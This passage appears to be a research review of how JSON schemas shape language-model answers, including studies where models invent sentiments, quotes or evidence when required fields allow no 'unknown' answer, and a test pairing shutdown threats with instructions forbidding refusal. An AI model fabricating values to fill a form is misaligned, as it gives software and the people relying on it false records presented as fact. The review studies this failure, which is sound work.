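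This is good evidence that JSON wasn't hiding a large emotional effect in these cases. But the stories hardly affected the decisions in either format, so there was little effect for a format to increase or reduce. The estimate for each format also had a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so there could still be a small difference between them.

The cases also had right answers, unlike questions about favourite fruit or support for a housing project. A clear rule may keep a model's decision stable when the format changes, but without one, smaller influences can sway it. Chun and Elkins tried three borderline cases, including one in which a student had to show "substantial progress". Approvals in that case were 8.2 points higher with the emotional story, though the difference was not significant. Running such cases in both formats would better test whether a schema affects judgments that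 the rules leave open.

### Measuring a model's values through a fixed form

A model's score on a questionnaire may not carry over to other question formats. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with their free-text responses to situations and found a median rank correlation of only 0.04. It also cites work that found fairly consistent values across multiple-choice and open-ended questions, so the gap is not always this large.

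Model rankings may be more stable than model scores. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two acceptable options and varied the topic and the role the model played. For some models, they also varied the language and temperature. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same. However, every scenario used the same two-option format. When Merzlyakova and colleagues changed the format, the order of their three models changed.

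The most relevant test of a model that will work inside other software uses that software's schema. A bank that receives a model's judgments in JSON learns little from the model's opinions in a chat window. Researchers making a broader claim about a model's values need to test several forms, with the options and fields in different orders and an explicit way to answer "unknown". They also need to repeat each form unchanged. Without such repeats, researchers could have mistaken much of Phi-4's ordinary inconsistency for an effect of asking it to explain itself.

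## Experiments on questions that cannot be answered

If a furniture shop's records show that a customer phoned but nobody transcribed the call, the only honest answer to a question about what the customer said is that the information is missing. A schema may have no place for that answer. Researchers have begun to test what models write in such cases, and whether an escape value such as "unknown" helps.

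### The PhantomFill test

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, ran the most direct test. Thirteen models received 40 social media posts, each with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of the replies. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Because they had no replies to read, any specific description counted as a fabrication.

The post and the question stayed the same in three answer formats:

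- **Prose:** two to four sentences.
- **Schema with escape values:** every field allows an escape, either "insufficient_evidence" for enums or null for text and lists.
- **Schema with required fields:** the model must pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and quote a typical reaction, with no escape value.

Usman defines two measures:

```
coerced fabrication rate = share of answers to the required-field schema
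                           that contain invented values
escape utilization rate  = 1 - share of answers to the escape-value schema
                               that contain invented values
```

A program calculated both from the JSON. Another language model judged the prose answers, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. As a control, the experiment also included posts with three replies that all took the same side, where a concrete answer was correct. The judge flagged none of the answers to these posts as fabrications.

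The table shows the percentage of answers that contained fabrications for nine of the models. Each figure is based on 40 answers, except those for Opus 4.8, which are based on 53 answers per schema.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema with required fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
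| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |

The other four models, all open and with 7 billion parameters or fewer, fabricated in at least 98% of their answers in every format.

GPT-5.5's fabrication rate changed the most across formats. It fabricated in 1 of 40 prose answers, none of the 40 with escape values, and all 40 with required fields. The increase with required fields is too large to be due to chance, even in a sample this small.

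The 100% figure, however, follows partly from the design. If the schema lists only sentiments, it excludes the true answer, so a model can avoid fabricating only by breaking the schema. The coerced fabrication rate therefore measures how often a model follows a schema that permits no true answer. The schema with escape values is a better test of honesty because it allows an answer that is both valid and true.

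Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, which fits GPT-5.5 and, to a lesser extent, Gemma 4 e4B, whose fabrication rate rose from 65% to 100%. But Sonnet 4.6 and the other eight open models already fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so a schema could not have caused most of their fabrications.

Escape values had mixed effects too. GPT-5.5 used them every time and Opus 4.8 nearly always. According to the paper's summary, all nine open models ignored them, but Gemma 4 26B fabricated less with them (60%) than in prose (88%).

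Haiku 4.5 did much worse with escape values than without. It refused to fill in the required-field schema in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't do so honestly. When the schema had escape values, it fabricated in 58% of its answers, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

### Constrained decoding with a legal escape value

A model that only reads a schema in its prompt can still refuse in prose. Usman repeated the test on five open models with constrained decoding, which blocks such refusals. In one version, the enums had no value for declining to answer. In the other, both enums allowed "insufficient_evidence", and the text and list fields could be null.

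The five models fabricated in 98% to 100% of their answers without escape values, and in all 200 answers when escape values were available. None of the models used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the typical reaction. In a fourth field, which asked how controversial the post was, Qwen2.5-7B wrote "insufficient_evidence" nine times and Llama 3.1 8B wrote it three times.

Usman interprets this pattern as a sign that the models avoid the escape value when using it would mean not giving an answer. The evidence for this is thin, because three of the five models never used the value at all.

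Not knowing about the escape values is unlikely to be the main reason the models fabricated answers. Software such as llama.cpp can enforce a schema without showing it to the model, but the same five models fabricated in 98% to 100% of their answers when the prompt included the schema with escape values.

A simpler explanation is that masking leaves the odds between legal values unchanged, so a model that gives "positive" a much higher probability than "insufficient_evidence" will still choose "positive". Getting the model to use the escape value takes something else, such as training or a clear instruction.

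### When an instruction forbids guessing

Lin's conflict test used contradictory definitions and did not show what happens when a prompt forbids guessing but the schema requires a value. Usman tested this on six models, using a system instruction not to infer sentiment and to state explicitly when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this instruction had cut fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%.

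With required fields, the instruction made no difference for GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma model. Opus 4.8 resisted with or without it. With the instruction, Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by writing null in every field.

Phi-4's null answers were honest, but the schema did not allow null or any other honest answer, so the instruction never produced an answer that was both honest and valid. A program that validated the output would have rejected the null answers, and constrained decoding would have prevented them.

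Usman ran only ten trials per model in this test. Ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true fabrication rate as low as about 72%, so the instruction could have had a moderate benefit that the test was too small to detect. Still, a developer who tells a model not to guess should also check that the schema has a place for "unknown".

### Enums and text fields

Usman's second set of inputs was 20 support tickets. Each listed details such as call length, priority and the number of earlier contacts, but the message itself read "call audio not transcribed". The required fields were the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quote.

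GPT-5.5 again fabricated in none of its prose answers, none of its answers with escape values and all of its answers with required fields. Results for the individual fields show where the fabrications were:

| Required field | Type | Answers with a fabrication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customer's sentiment | Enum | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum length | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Text | 0 of 20 |

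In the text field, GPT-5.5 wrote disclaimers such as "no quote available". The enum field did not allow disclaimers, so the model picked a label such as "frustrated". These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 quotes customers whose words it was never given.

The label "frustrated" may also be a guess from context rather than pure invention. A person who saw a high-priority ticket from a customer who had already called three times might guess the same. But the shop can't tell from the finished record whether the label is a guess or is based on the customer's own words.

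Usman recommends a simple check that flags every required enum without an escape value, and says it would have caught every case of 100% fabrication in the study. That claim is too optimistic, because six of the open models also reached 100% when the schema had escape values. Text fields aren't a reliable safeguard either, because in the tests with constrained decoding, the open models typically filled the text field with a reaction that nobody had written.

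None of the three Claude models fabricated anything on the tickets, in any format. When the transcript was present, they and GPT-5.5 filled in every required field correctly, so general caution alone does not explain the refusals.

Sonnet 4.6 is the strangest case, because it invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials and never invented anything about a customer. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage making up one person's words more than summarising a crowd. But the ticket schema also asked for a word-for-word quote, which made the missing evidence more obvious. Removing the quote field would help separate the two explanations.

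### Three ways out of an impossible form

When a model has no evidence for a required field, it can invent a value, return null or another escape value, or break the schema. Each of these causes problems for the software that receives the output.

| Response | Example | Effect on the software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invent a value | `"frustrated"` | It accepts the value, and nothing marks it as false |
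| Use an escape value | `null` | It accepts the value if the schema allows it, but later steps must handle the gap |
| Break the schema in prose | "There is no transcript, so I can't say." | It can't parse the answer and reports an error |
| Break the schema in JSON | `{"status": "insufficient_data", ...}` | It can parse the answer, but validation fails |

The last two rows are both forms of refusal. With required fields, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 refused in prose on all 20 tickets without transcripts. Opus 4.8 instead returned a JSON object of its own design, with a status and a reason. Usman calls this a structured refusal and recommends that AI companies train models to produce it. A program could use the reason to send the ticket to a person, but only if its developer had planned for an object that doesn't match the schema.

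Existing systems give limited help when a question cannot be answered. OpenAI's API flags safety refusals in a way that software can detect, but that flag does not cover a missing transcript, which is not a safety problem.

Breaking the schema also protects the data only if the software doesn't retry. On the social media posts, Opus 4.8 broke the required schema in 39 of 53 trials and fabricated in seven. Suppose a program makes up to five attempts to get a response that fits the schema, and each attempt has the same 13% chance of a fabrication. The chance of storing a fabrication is then 1 - 0.87^5, or about 50%.

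Null is the least harmful output when a question cannot be answered, provided the schema permits it and the model uses it. In the experiment on social media posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced no fabrications and no broken output. According to Google Cloud's *Structured output*, marking a field as required forces the model to give a value, and if the prompt has too little context, the model relies mainly on its training data. Google Cloud's code sample *Controlled generation JSON output with null values* shows how to allow null in that situation.

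#### How benchmarks treat missing values

Benchmarks for data extraction increasingly treat null as a correct answer. The document-extraction benchmark *VAREX* (2026) prompts models to return null for missing fields. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026), from the makers of the extraction product LlamaExtract, gives credit for a correct null and describes inventing a value for a blank field as the characteristic error on dense forms.

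Credit for a null matters because a model could only gain by guessing if a benchmark gave no points for either a null or a wrong guess.

Another benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026) from Contextual AI, distinguishes a null from a field that the model left out. It also separates two errors that a single accuracy score would combine: giving a value when the correct answer is null, which adds false information, and leaving out a field when the document contains its value, which loses true information. A bank checking a loan application might tolerate a missing value far better than an invented one, since a person can look up a missing figure but may never question a false one.

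#### Placeholders for required values

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, Apple's benchmark for extracting data from images, chose a different rule. Their prompt tells the model never to hallucinate values, and to fill required fields that it can't read from the image with placeholders. The model should use the schema's own default if there is one. Otherwise, it follows these rules:

| Type of field | Placeholder |
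| --- | --- |
| Text | `#` |
| Number | `0`, or the nearest value that the schema allows |
| True or false | `false` |
| Date | `1970-01-01` |
| Enum | The first value in the list |

Where the schema doesn't permit null, a missing answer is replaced with a placeholder. This rule guarantees valid output, but some placeholders could be mistaken for real answers. A "#" in a name field is obviously not a name, whereas a 0 in a field for unpaid invoices could be real. The rule for enums is the riskiest because it uses the first listed value. In the furniture shop's schema, the first sentiment is "positive", so every ticket without text would be recorded as positive.

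The model made up that label, even though it followed its instructions exactly. Feng and colleagues applied the same rules when they created the correct answers, so their benchmark counts the label as correct. They produced 114,000 training examples the same way, which could teach a model to choose the first value in a list when evidence is missing. Developers who need placeholders can avoid the ambiguity by making "unknown" the first value of every enum.

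### How far PhantomFill's results extend

*PhantomFill* has a single author, and no independent group seems to have repeated its comparison of the three formats. Its inputs cover two subjects, are all in English and come from templates. The largest differences are too big to be due to small samples, but the study can't show how often models fabricate answers when given ordinary business data, where most fields have an answer.

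Usman also ran the GPT and Claude models through Codex and Claude Code, the companies' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that such instructions would make the schema's effect look smaller, but they could equally make it look larger, for example if they included an instruction to complete every task. The two tools probably have different instructions, so comparing GPT-5.5 with Claude is partly a comparison of the tools.

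The frontier models read the schemas in their prompts, but nothing forced their output to match. In strict schema mode, Haiku 4.5 couldn't have written its prose refusals and Opus 4.8 couldn't have invented its own object. The evidence doesn't show whether they would then fabricate answers or whether the API would return some other kind of refusal. This gap is important because many companies use strict mode in their products.

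### Other tests of permission to decline

#### Evidence for a two-chamber parliament in the seventh century

Sanaei and Rajabzadeh (2025), in *Depth and Autonomy*, gave GPT-5 a letter of advice written in 659 to a governor of Egypt and asked for evidence that the letter advocates bicameralism, a legislature with two chambers. The letter contains no such evidence. Some prompts asked for 0 to 10 pieces of evidence and others for 1 to 10. Half the prompts also said the model could answer "There is no evidence for that!"

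Each version ran 50 times. The table shows the average number of pieces of evidence that GPT-5 gave.

| Number requested | No mention of declining | Permission to decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 10 | 5.26 | 0.00 |
| 1 to 10 | 7.36 | 0.16 |

The top row suggests that permitting an escape value may not be enough. Zero was an acceptable number in both versions, but GPT-5 used it reliably only when the prompt stated that there might be no evidence. The same sentence worked almost as well when the requested range excluded zero, and the model ignored the minimum and gave nothing in 49 of 50 runs.

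This result supports Usman's finding that GPT-5.5 used escape values well, and it comes from a different task and research team. But the experiment used one letter and one question. It also had no version in which the evidence existed, so it could not show whether the extra sentence made GPT-5 overlook real evidence.

#### Quantities that only a calculation can supply

In Usman's tests, small models rarely chose the honest option. In *PEN-STACK*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) got a very different result with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. They study genome writing, the insertion of long pieces of DNA at chosen places in a genome. Three models received 40 design goals, each requiring six quantities, such as the expected number of insertions in the wrong place. Specialised software can calculate these quantities, but a language model can't.

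With a simple prompt and no software to call, the models made up 97% to 100% of the 240 quantities. When instructed not to fabricate quantities, the two larger models made up none and the smallest made up five.

A small model can therefore withhold an answer when a prompt tells it to. The result may differ from *PhantomFill*'s because of the questions asked. A missing measurement is easier to recognise than a missing mood, and a number that nobody has calculated offers no tempting clues, whereas a post with 12,400 likes does. The coaching may also have been more explicit than an escape value in a schema. The study didn't compare prose with JSON, so we can't tell from it which of these differences mattered.

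Mahaboob Ali and colleagues still don't recommend relying on prompts. Zero fabrications out of 240 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, and a prompt that works for one model may fail for another. Their software accepts a quantity only if a tool has calculated it, and otherwise returns an explicit "known-unknown". No model fabricated anything when it had access to the tools, but the smallest model obtained only 27% of the quantities, compared with 81% and 84% for the other two.

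#### Null as padding in a diffusion model

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation*, tested the use of null in LLaDA, a diffusion model that fills in blanks in any order. The model extracted facts from short biographies. One version of the prompt gave it a JSON template with a fixed number of blank tokens for each value. Another also told it to use null for anything left over.

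With an ordinary prompt, about 40% of the fields contained information the biography didn't support. The fixed template raised this to 46%, apparently because the model wrote extra text to fill the space. Allowing null lowered it to 33–34%. Null served both to mark missing information and to pad short answers, so the improvement doesn't show how well the model recognised missing facts.

### Instructions to answer every question

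A schema with required fields implies that an answer must exist, and some prompts make this explicit. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) tested 11 models on 291 tasks of three kinds: recognising that a question has no answer, asking for clarification, and finding errors in a proposed solution. The study scored 67,221 responses, including those from several other conditions.

Kumar originally wanted to know whether threats, such as a warning that the model would be shut down, would affect the model's answers. Threats alone made almost no difference, but a sentence at the end of the task did. For the questions without an answer, this sentence instructed the model to choose A, B, C or D and included the words "Do not refuse to answer or claim insufficient information". The table shows the overall accuracy of seven of the models, in percent, when Kumar combined such a sentence with a harmless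 system message.

| Model | Normal prompt | With the added instruction | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4 | 57.5 | -26.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.3 | 63.3 | -17.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1 | 62.3 | -15.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6 | 70.3 | -9.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8 | 63.3 | -5.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.7 | 76.9 | -2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5 | 82.4 | -2.2 |

Kumar counts eight of the 11 models as significantly worse, but one of them, Gemma 3 27B, has a p-value of 0.015. That is above the stricter threshold of 0.0045 that Kumar uses elsewhere to correct for testing 11 models.

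The accuracy figure combines all three kinds of task, each of which had its own instruction. The error-finding instruction required the model to accept that the solution was correct. A model that obeyed would lose points without fabricating anything, so this result does not show that the eight models invented facts.

The clearest evidence of fabrication comes from the unanswerable questions alone. With the normal prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro declined to answer all of them, even though the answer options were just letters. With both a threat and the added instruction, it declined only 15.7% of the time, while its accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. The model could tell the two kinds of question apart under normal conditions, so it gave fewer honest answers because the instruction suppressed them, not because it lacked knowledge.

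Whether that is a failure depends on what the developer wanted. The prompt explicitly forbade the answer that Kumar scored as correct, so the model had to disobey the prompt to be marked correct. An instruction to guess may be right for a quiz, but it would be dangerous in a system that stores medical records. A required enum that lacks an option such as "unknown" can have the same effect, even if nobody told the model to guess.

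Kumar attributes the Claude models' resistance to Anthropic's training method, but comparing finished models from different companies can't isolate the cause. The resistance also had limits, since Haiku 4.5's score for asking for clarification fell by 14 points and Sonnet 4.6's by 20 with a threat and the added instruction. Sonnet 4.6 had also invented the mood of a crowd in most of Usman's trials, so its ability to decline one kind of impossible question is weak evidence of how it will handle another.

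## Benchmarks and logs of outputs that break the schema

Models also break schemas when the input contains every answer they need. Some of these failures are trivial, such as a renamed key, but others hide a second error. Many wrong answers also follow the schema.

### Renamed keys in grant notices

AI4RA's *Structured-output ablation* (2026) compared three ways of requesting the same data. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b read 28 award notices from the US National Science Foundation and extracted details such as dates and amounts. It processed each notice five times in each setting, with the same prompt and scanned text. The schema declares 41 properties and requires 12 of them.

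| Setting | Complete answers | Strictly valid | Valid if extra keys are ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSON requested in the prompt | 140 of 140 | 0% | 55.7% |
| JSON mode | 140 of 140 | 0% | 57.1% |
| Strict schema mode | 138 of 140 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages for strict schema mode leave out the two incomplete answers. JSON mode made no real difference because the model was already writing readable JSON. The problem was the names of the keys:

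| Key in the schema | Key the model wrote | Answers affected in JSON mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `total_intended_amount` | `total_intended_award_amount` | 138 of 140 |
| `total_obligated_to_date` | `total_amount_obligated_to_date` | 136 of 140 |
| `start_date`, `end_date` | `award_period_start_date`, `award_period_end_date` | 40 of 140 |

A validator that ignores extra keys can miss a renamed field. More than half the answers passed this looser check, although nearly all of them had renamed the field for the intended amount. That field is apparently optional, so an answer could pass with no amount under the name other software would look for.

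The 0% result is limited evidence against prompting alone, because the prompt apparently didn't give the exact key names. The experiment therefore compares a loose description with an enforced schema. Putting the full schema in the prompt might have worked much better, even without enforcement. AI4RA suggests that a more explicit prompt could have prevented many of the failures, but hasn't tested one.

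Strict schema mode had almost no effect on speed or typical answer length. Both of its failures came from the same notice, when the answer reached the 16,384-token limit and stopped in the middle of the JSON. The model's other three attempts at that notice succeeded. Doubling the limit stopped the truncation, but nine requests then ran past the program's four-minute timeout, and the number of usable answers fell from 138 to 130.

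These results come from one model on one service. In separate trials on the same service, Llama 3.3 70B produced truncated JSON in strict schema mode, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b produced invalid JSON in JSON mode. Developers therefore need to test each model they use.

### Failures with the full schema in the prompt

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma gave nine GPT and Claude models the full schema in the prompt, with nothing to enforce it. The models answered general-knowledge and finance questions in three steps: they listed the people and things in the question, gathered facts about them, and wrote an answer. Each step had its own schema, with limits such as text length and the format of identifiers.

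Pydantic, a Python library for validating data, checked every answer. If an answer failed, the software returned the error message to the model, which had up to three more attempts. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed:

| Main failure | Attempts | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JSON inside a Markdown code fence | 681 | 60.5% |
| Text outside the length limits | 263 | 23.4% |
| Identifier in the wrong form | 126 | 11.2% |
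| A copy of the schema instead of an answer | 38 | 3.4% |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% |
| Value missing from the enum's list | 8 | 0.7% |
| Unreadable JSON | 1 | 0.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 used code fences in all 475 of its first attempts, although the prompt forbade them. The model accounts for 878 of the 1,126 failures, so the table mostly describes its failures.

#### Errors inside code fences

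When Amit Verma stripped the fences and checked the answers again, only 48% were valid. Nearly all the others contained text that was too long.

The original error messages did not show this. Suppose a schema limits a note to 250 characters, and the model writes a 300-character note and wraps the JSON in a code fence. The validator can't parse the fence as JSON, so it stops before checking the note's length. A developer who sees only that error might conclude that removing the fence will fix the answer.

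The 48% figure also depends heavily on Haiku 4.5, which wrote 640 of the 681 fenced answers. Removing the fence fixed 45% of Haiku's fenced answers but 90% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

#### Rules that cause their own failures

Some failures came from choices in the schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the 250-character limit on notes eight times, with notes of 251 to 315 characters. When Amit Verma rechecked the model's stored answers against a schema with higher length limits, all 18 of its length failures passed, and its overall failure rate fell from 15.7% to 5.6%. A limit may still be necessary, for example if the text has to fit on a label, but a developer can avoid many failures by checking how long typical answers are before setting it.

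Another rule required identifiers to start with a lowercase letter. A GPT-5.6 model turned a street address into `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the address but breaks the rule. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have been valid, but the task included no instruction to add "building".

The same pattern limited identifiers to 31 characters, so overlong identifiers produced the same kind of error as those with a forbidden character. When two GPT-5.6 models used a pattern that allowed a leading digit, leading-digit errors fell from four to none, while overlong identifiers rose from four to ten. These numbers are too small to show that the new pattern made identifiers longer, but they show that relaxing one part of a rule leaves the other part in force.

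### Why one validity rate misleads

The same set of attempts can produce very different validity rates, depending on what the developer counts:

| What counts as a success | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| A valid attempt, including retries | 71.8% |
| The same, without Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.7% |
| A valid first attempt | 75.7% |
| A valid first attempt after removing code fences | 85.8% |
| A run that completes all three steps, with retries | 97.4% |

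A developer who wants to know whether the system eventually works would use the last figure, but it doesn't show how many attempts that takes. Haiku 4.5 completed 85.5% of its runs and needed 9.36 attempts per completed run, when three would have been enough if every attempt had succeeded.

Models with similar failure rates can also fail for different reasons. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o each failed on 14% to 16% of attempts. GPT-4o-mini's main problem was malformed identifiers, Sonnet 4.6's was overlong text, and GPT-4o's was returning a copy of the schema. Raising the length limits would have helped Sonnet 4.6 but would not have prevented most of GPT-4o's failures.

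Counting only the first error can make a better prompt appear to cause new problems. Amit Verma tested Haiku 4.5 with a prompt that showed one correct answer and one incorrect answer in a code fence. The share of attempts with fences was 49% with the original prompt and 25% with the new one, but the share recorded as length errors rose from 14% to 23%. This rise was mostly due to existing errors becoming visible. When Verma included the errors hidden inside fences, the share of attempts with a length error was about the same for both prompts, at 37% and 38%.

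### What retries can and can't repair

Retries usually corrected formatting mistakes, leading to a valid answer in 679 of the 704 cases where the first attempt failed. Haiku 4.5 eventually produced a valid answer in 451 of the 475 cases where its first attempt failed, and it never used a code fence after its second attempt.

The other 24 cases all ended with text that was too long. In each one, the first attempt had already exceeded the same length limit inside its code fence, but the error message mentioned only unreadable JSON. In 23 of them, the model received only one message about the length before it ran out of attempts.

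Amit Verma proposes removing the fence before validation, so that the first error message includes any problem in the fenced output. This would have changed 354 of the 1,101 retry messages in the study, but he hasn't tested whether it would lead to more valid answers. A clear message doesn't always help. GPT-4o-mini failed to complete one run because it kept breaking a rule about identifiers, even though every error message gave the required pattern.

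The study also included no retries without an error message, so its results can't separate the effect of the message from that of another attempt. But Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, so resending the original request would probably have produced much the same fenced answer.

Retries also can't repair a value that is valid but wrong, because the validator accepts it.

### Valid answers with wrong values

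In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 21 models 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each with a schema for the answer. They also used 115 meeting transcripts and 209 documents converted from images, all supplied as text so that differences in vision or speech recognition wouldn't affect the results.

The table shows five models' results on the Wikipedia questions, in percent. "Correct values" is the share of expected values that the model reproduced exactly, and any answer that broke the schema scored zero.

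| Model | Valid answers | Correct values | Fully correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 48.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2 | 83.0 | 52.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.4 | 80.9 | 45.9 |
| Schematron-8B | 99.0 | 75.4 | 38.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8 | 69.3 | 37.6 |

Sixteen models followed the schema more than 97% of the time but still got 17% to 25% of the values wrong. The paper gives this range as 17% to 31%, but the 31% is for GPT-OSS-20B, which often broke the schema. About 81% of the values in its valid answers were correct, close to the better models' results.

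The scoring was strict. "United States" was wrong if the expected answer was "American", and correct items in the wrong order scored zero. A sample schema also includes a free-text `reasoning` field, which two good answers would rarely word the same way. On a more lenient measure that gives credit for shared words, GPT-5.4 scored 88.7%, compared with 82.5% under the strict scoring.

Some errors were real, however. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded the range as "25 to 35". No validator could catch that without access to the transcript.

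Meeting transcripts were by far the hardest material. Qwen3-30B gave valid answers 99% of the time but got only 20% of the values exactly right, and the best model reached 24%. Singh and colleagues work for JigsawStack, whose model Interfaze-Beta is in the ranking but didn't come first.

The enforcement test used the transcripts and three models. Each table cell gives the result with the schema only in the prompt, then with enforcement added. The last column estimates accuracy among the valid answers by dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid answers.

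| Model | Valid answers (%) | Correct values (%) | Correct values within valid answers (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 95.6 | 23.7 → 27.0 | 28 → 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3 → 86.9 | 19.0 → 21.2 | 25 → 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9 → 80.8 | 18.0 → 17.3 | 21 → 21 |

Enforcement changed how many answers were valid but barely changed their accuracy. GPT-5.4 produced fewer valid answers with enforcement, which shouldn't happen if every answer finishes. Singh and colleagues don't explain the drop, but their limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have cut some answers off.

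### Enforcement with and without a schema in the prompt

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared five combinations of prompting and enforcement. It tested GPT-4o and 22 open models of up to 70 billion parameters on 995 office emails, such as requests for sick leave or equipment loans. Every email contained all the information needed to fill in its schema.

The table adds up the results for all the models. A single answer can contain several wrong or missing values.

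| Schema and example in the prompt | What the API enforced | Fully correct answers | Wrong values or extra keys | Missing keys or values | Failed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Nothing | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Yes | Valid JSON | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Yes | The schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |
| No | Valid JSON | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
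| No | The schema | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |

Adding a schema and an example to the prompt raised the number of fully correct answers by a quarter, from 6,129 to 7,646, even though the API already enforced the schema. This supports the advice from vLLM's developers to put the schema in the prompt as well as enforce it. The example may account for some of the gain, since it always appeared with the schema.

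When the schema was already in the prompt, enforcing it almost eliminated failed answers but slightly reduced the number of fully correct ones. Wrong values and extra keys rose by 46%. Part of that increase comes from how errors were counted, because an answer that fails outright contributes no wrong values, and enforcement made about 1,600 such answers readable.

But enforcement also made some good answers worse. DeepSeek-R1 14B gave 433 perfect answers without it and 364 with it. The DeepSeek-R1 models normally write out their reasoning before they answer, and enforcing JSON from the first token may have prevented that, though the study didn't test this explanation.

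JSON mode would have accepted even an empty pair of braces, and with the same prompt it raised the number of missing keys and values from 2,879 to 13,506.

Tenckhoff and colleagues conclude that prompting strategy matters more than model size, but the largest differences in the table come from the fourth row, where the models had no information about which fields to write. The number of fully correct answers differed much less among the three methods that put a schema in the prompt.

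### Missing keys, nulls and wrong values

Benchmarks differ in how they count a missing answer. The table shows how three of them would treat a support ticket with a field for the order number: LLMStructBench, the ExtractBench by Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues at Contextual AI, and the ExtractBench by Zhang and colleagues at LlamaIndex.

| Ticket | Model's answer | LLMStructBench | Contextual AI's ExtractBench | LlamaIndex's ExtractBench |
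| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order 4471 | Key left out | Missing key and missing value | Omission | Wrong |
| Order 4471 | `null` | Missing value | Recorded separately from a missing key | Wrong |
| Order 4471 | `4417` | Wrong value | Wrong value | Wrong |
| No order number | `4471` | Doesn't arise | Hallucination | Wrong |
| No order number | Key left out | Doesn't arise | Recorded separately from null | Correct |

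LlamaIndex's rule suits software that treats a missing key and a null the same way, but it would be too lenient for a program that crashes when a required key is absent. LLMStructBench also has a category for correct values of the wrong type, such as the text "42" in place of the number 42. This mistake can also make the inputs to a function call invalid.

A medical payment statement in LlamaIndex's benchmark shows how three systems can fail on the same page:

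- Claude Code with Opus 4.8 returned no allowed amount for two claims, although the page lists $716 and $696.
- GPT-5.4 Nano gave a patient's name as "RECIPIENT NAME", which is a column heading.
- Datalab, a commercial extraction service, copied a claim's status into another status field that should have been blank.

A check of keys and types would probably accept all three answers, provided that the schema allowed a missing amount.

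#### Lists that stop early

In long documents, the main problem was missing records. Zhang and colleagues measured precision, the share of returned values that were correct, and recall, the share of expected values that the system returned correctly. On documents of up to 10 pages, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about 88% on both. On documents of more than 50 pages, its precision was still 84%, but its recall fell to 27%.

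A schema gives little protection against this kind of omission. One financial filing in the benchmark lists 3,063 holdings, and a list of only the first 800 would still match the schema. A developer could set a minimum length for the list, but only after finding out how many records the document contains. If the document has a row count or a printed total, checking the output against it would be more practical.

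LlamaIndex sells the extraction system that ranked first in this benchmark, so the system's lead deserves some caution. Comparing the same model's results on short and long documents also shows the loss of records, so that finding doesn't depend on the ranking.

### When strict schema mode returns no valid answer

Besides the safety refusals and truncated answers that vendors exclude from their guarantees, developers have to deal with schemas that the API won't accept.

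Ferguson and colleagues tested six GPT, Gemini and Claude models from 2025 on 35 PDF documents. Their five schemas had between 12 and 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 answers were valid, compared with 77 in strict schema mode.

Most of this drop came from a single schema for résumés. When the schema was included in the prompt, 26 of 42 answers were valid, but all three companies' APIs rejected it in strict schema mode. On the other four schemas, 81 of 168 answers were valid without strict schema mode and 77 with it. The results therefore reflect which schemas the APIs accepted more than the quality of constrained decoding.

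Ferguson and colleagues also suggest that constrained decoding made GPT-5 less accurate, because its score on credit agreements fell from 87% to 70%. But an invalid answer scored zero on all 13 fields in an agreement, so two failed documents out of ten would account for the whole drop.

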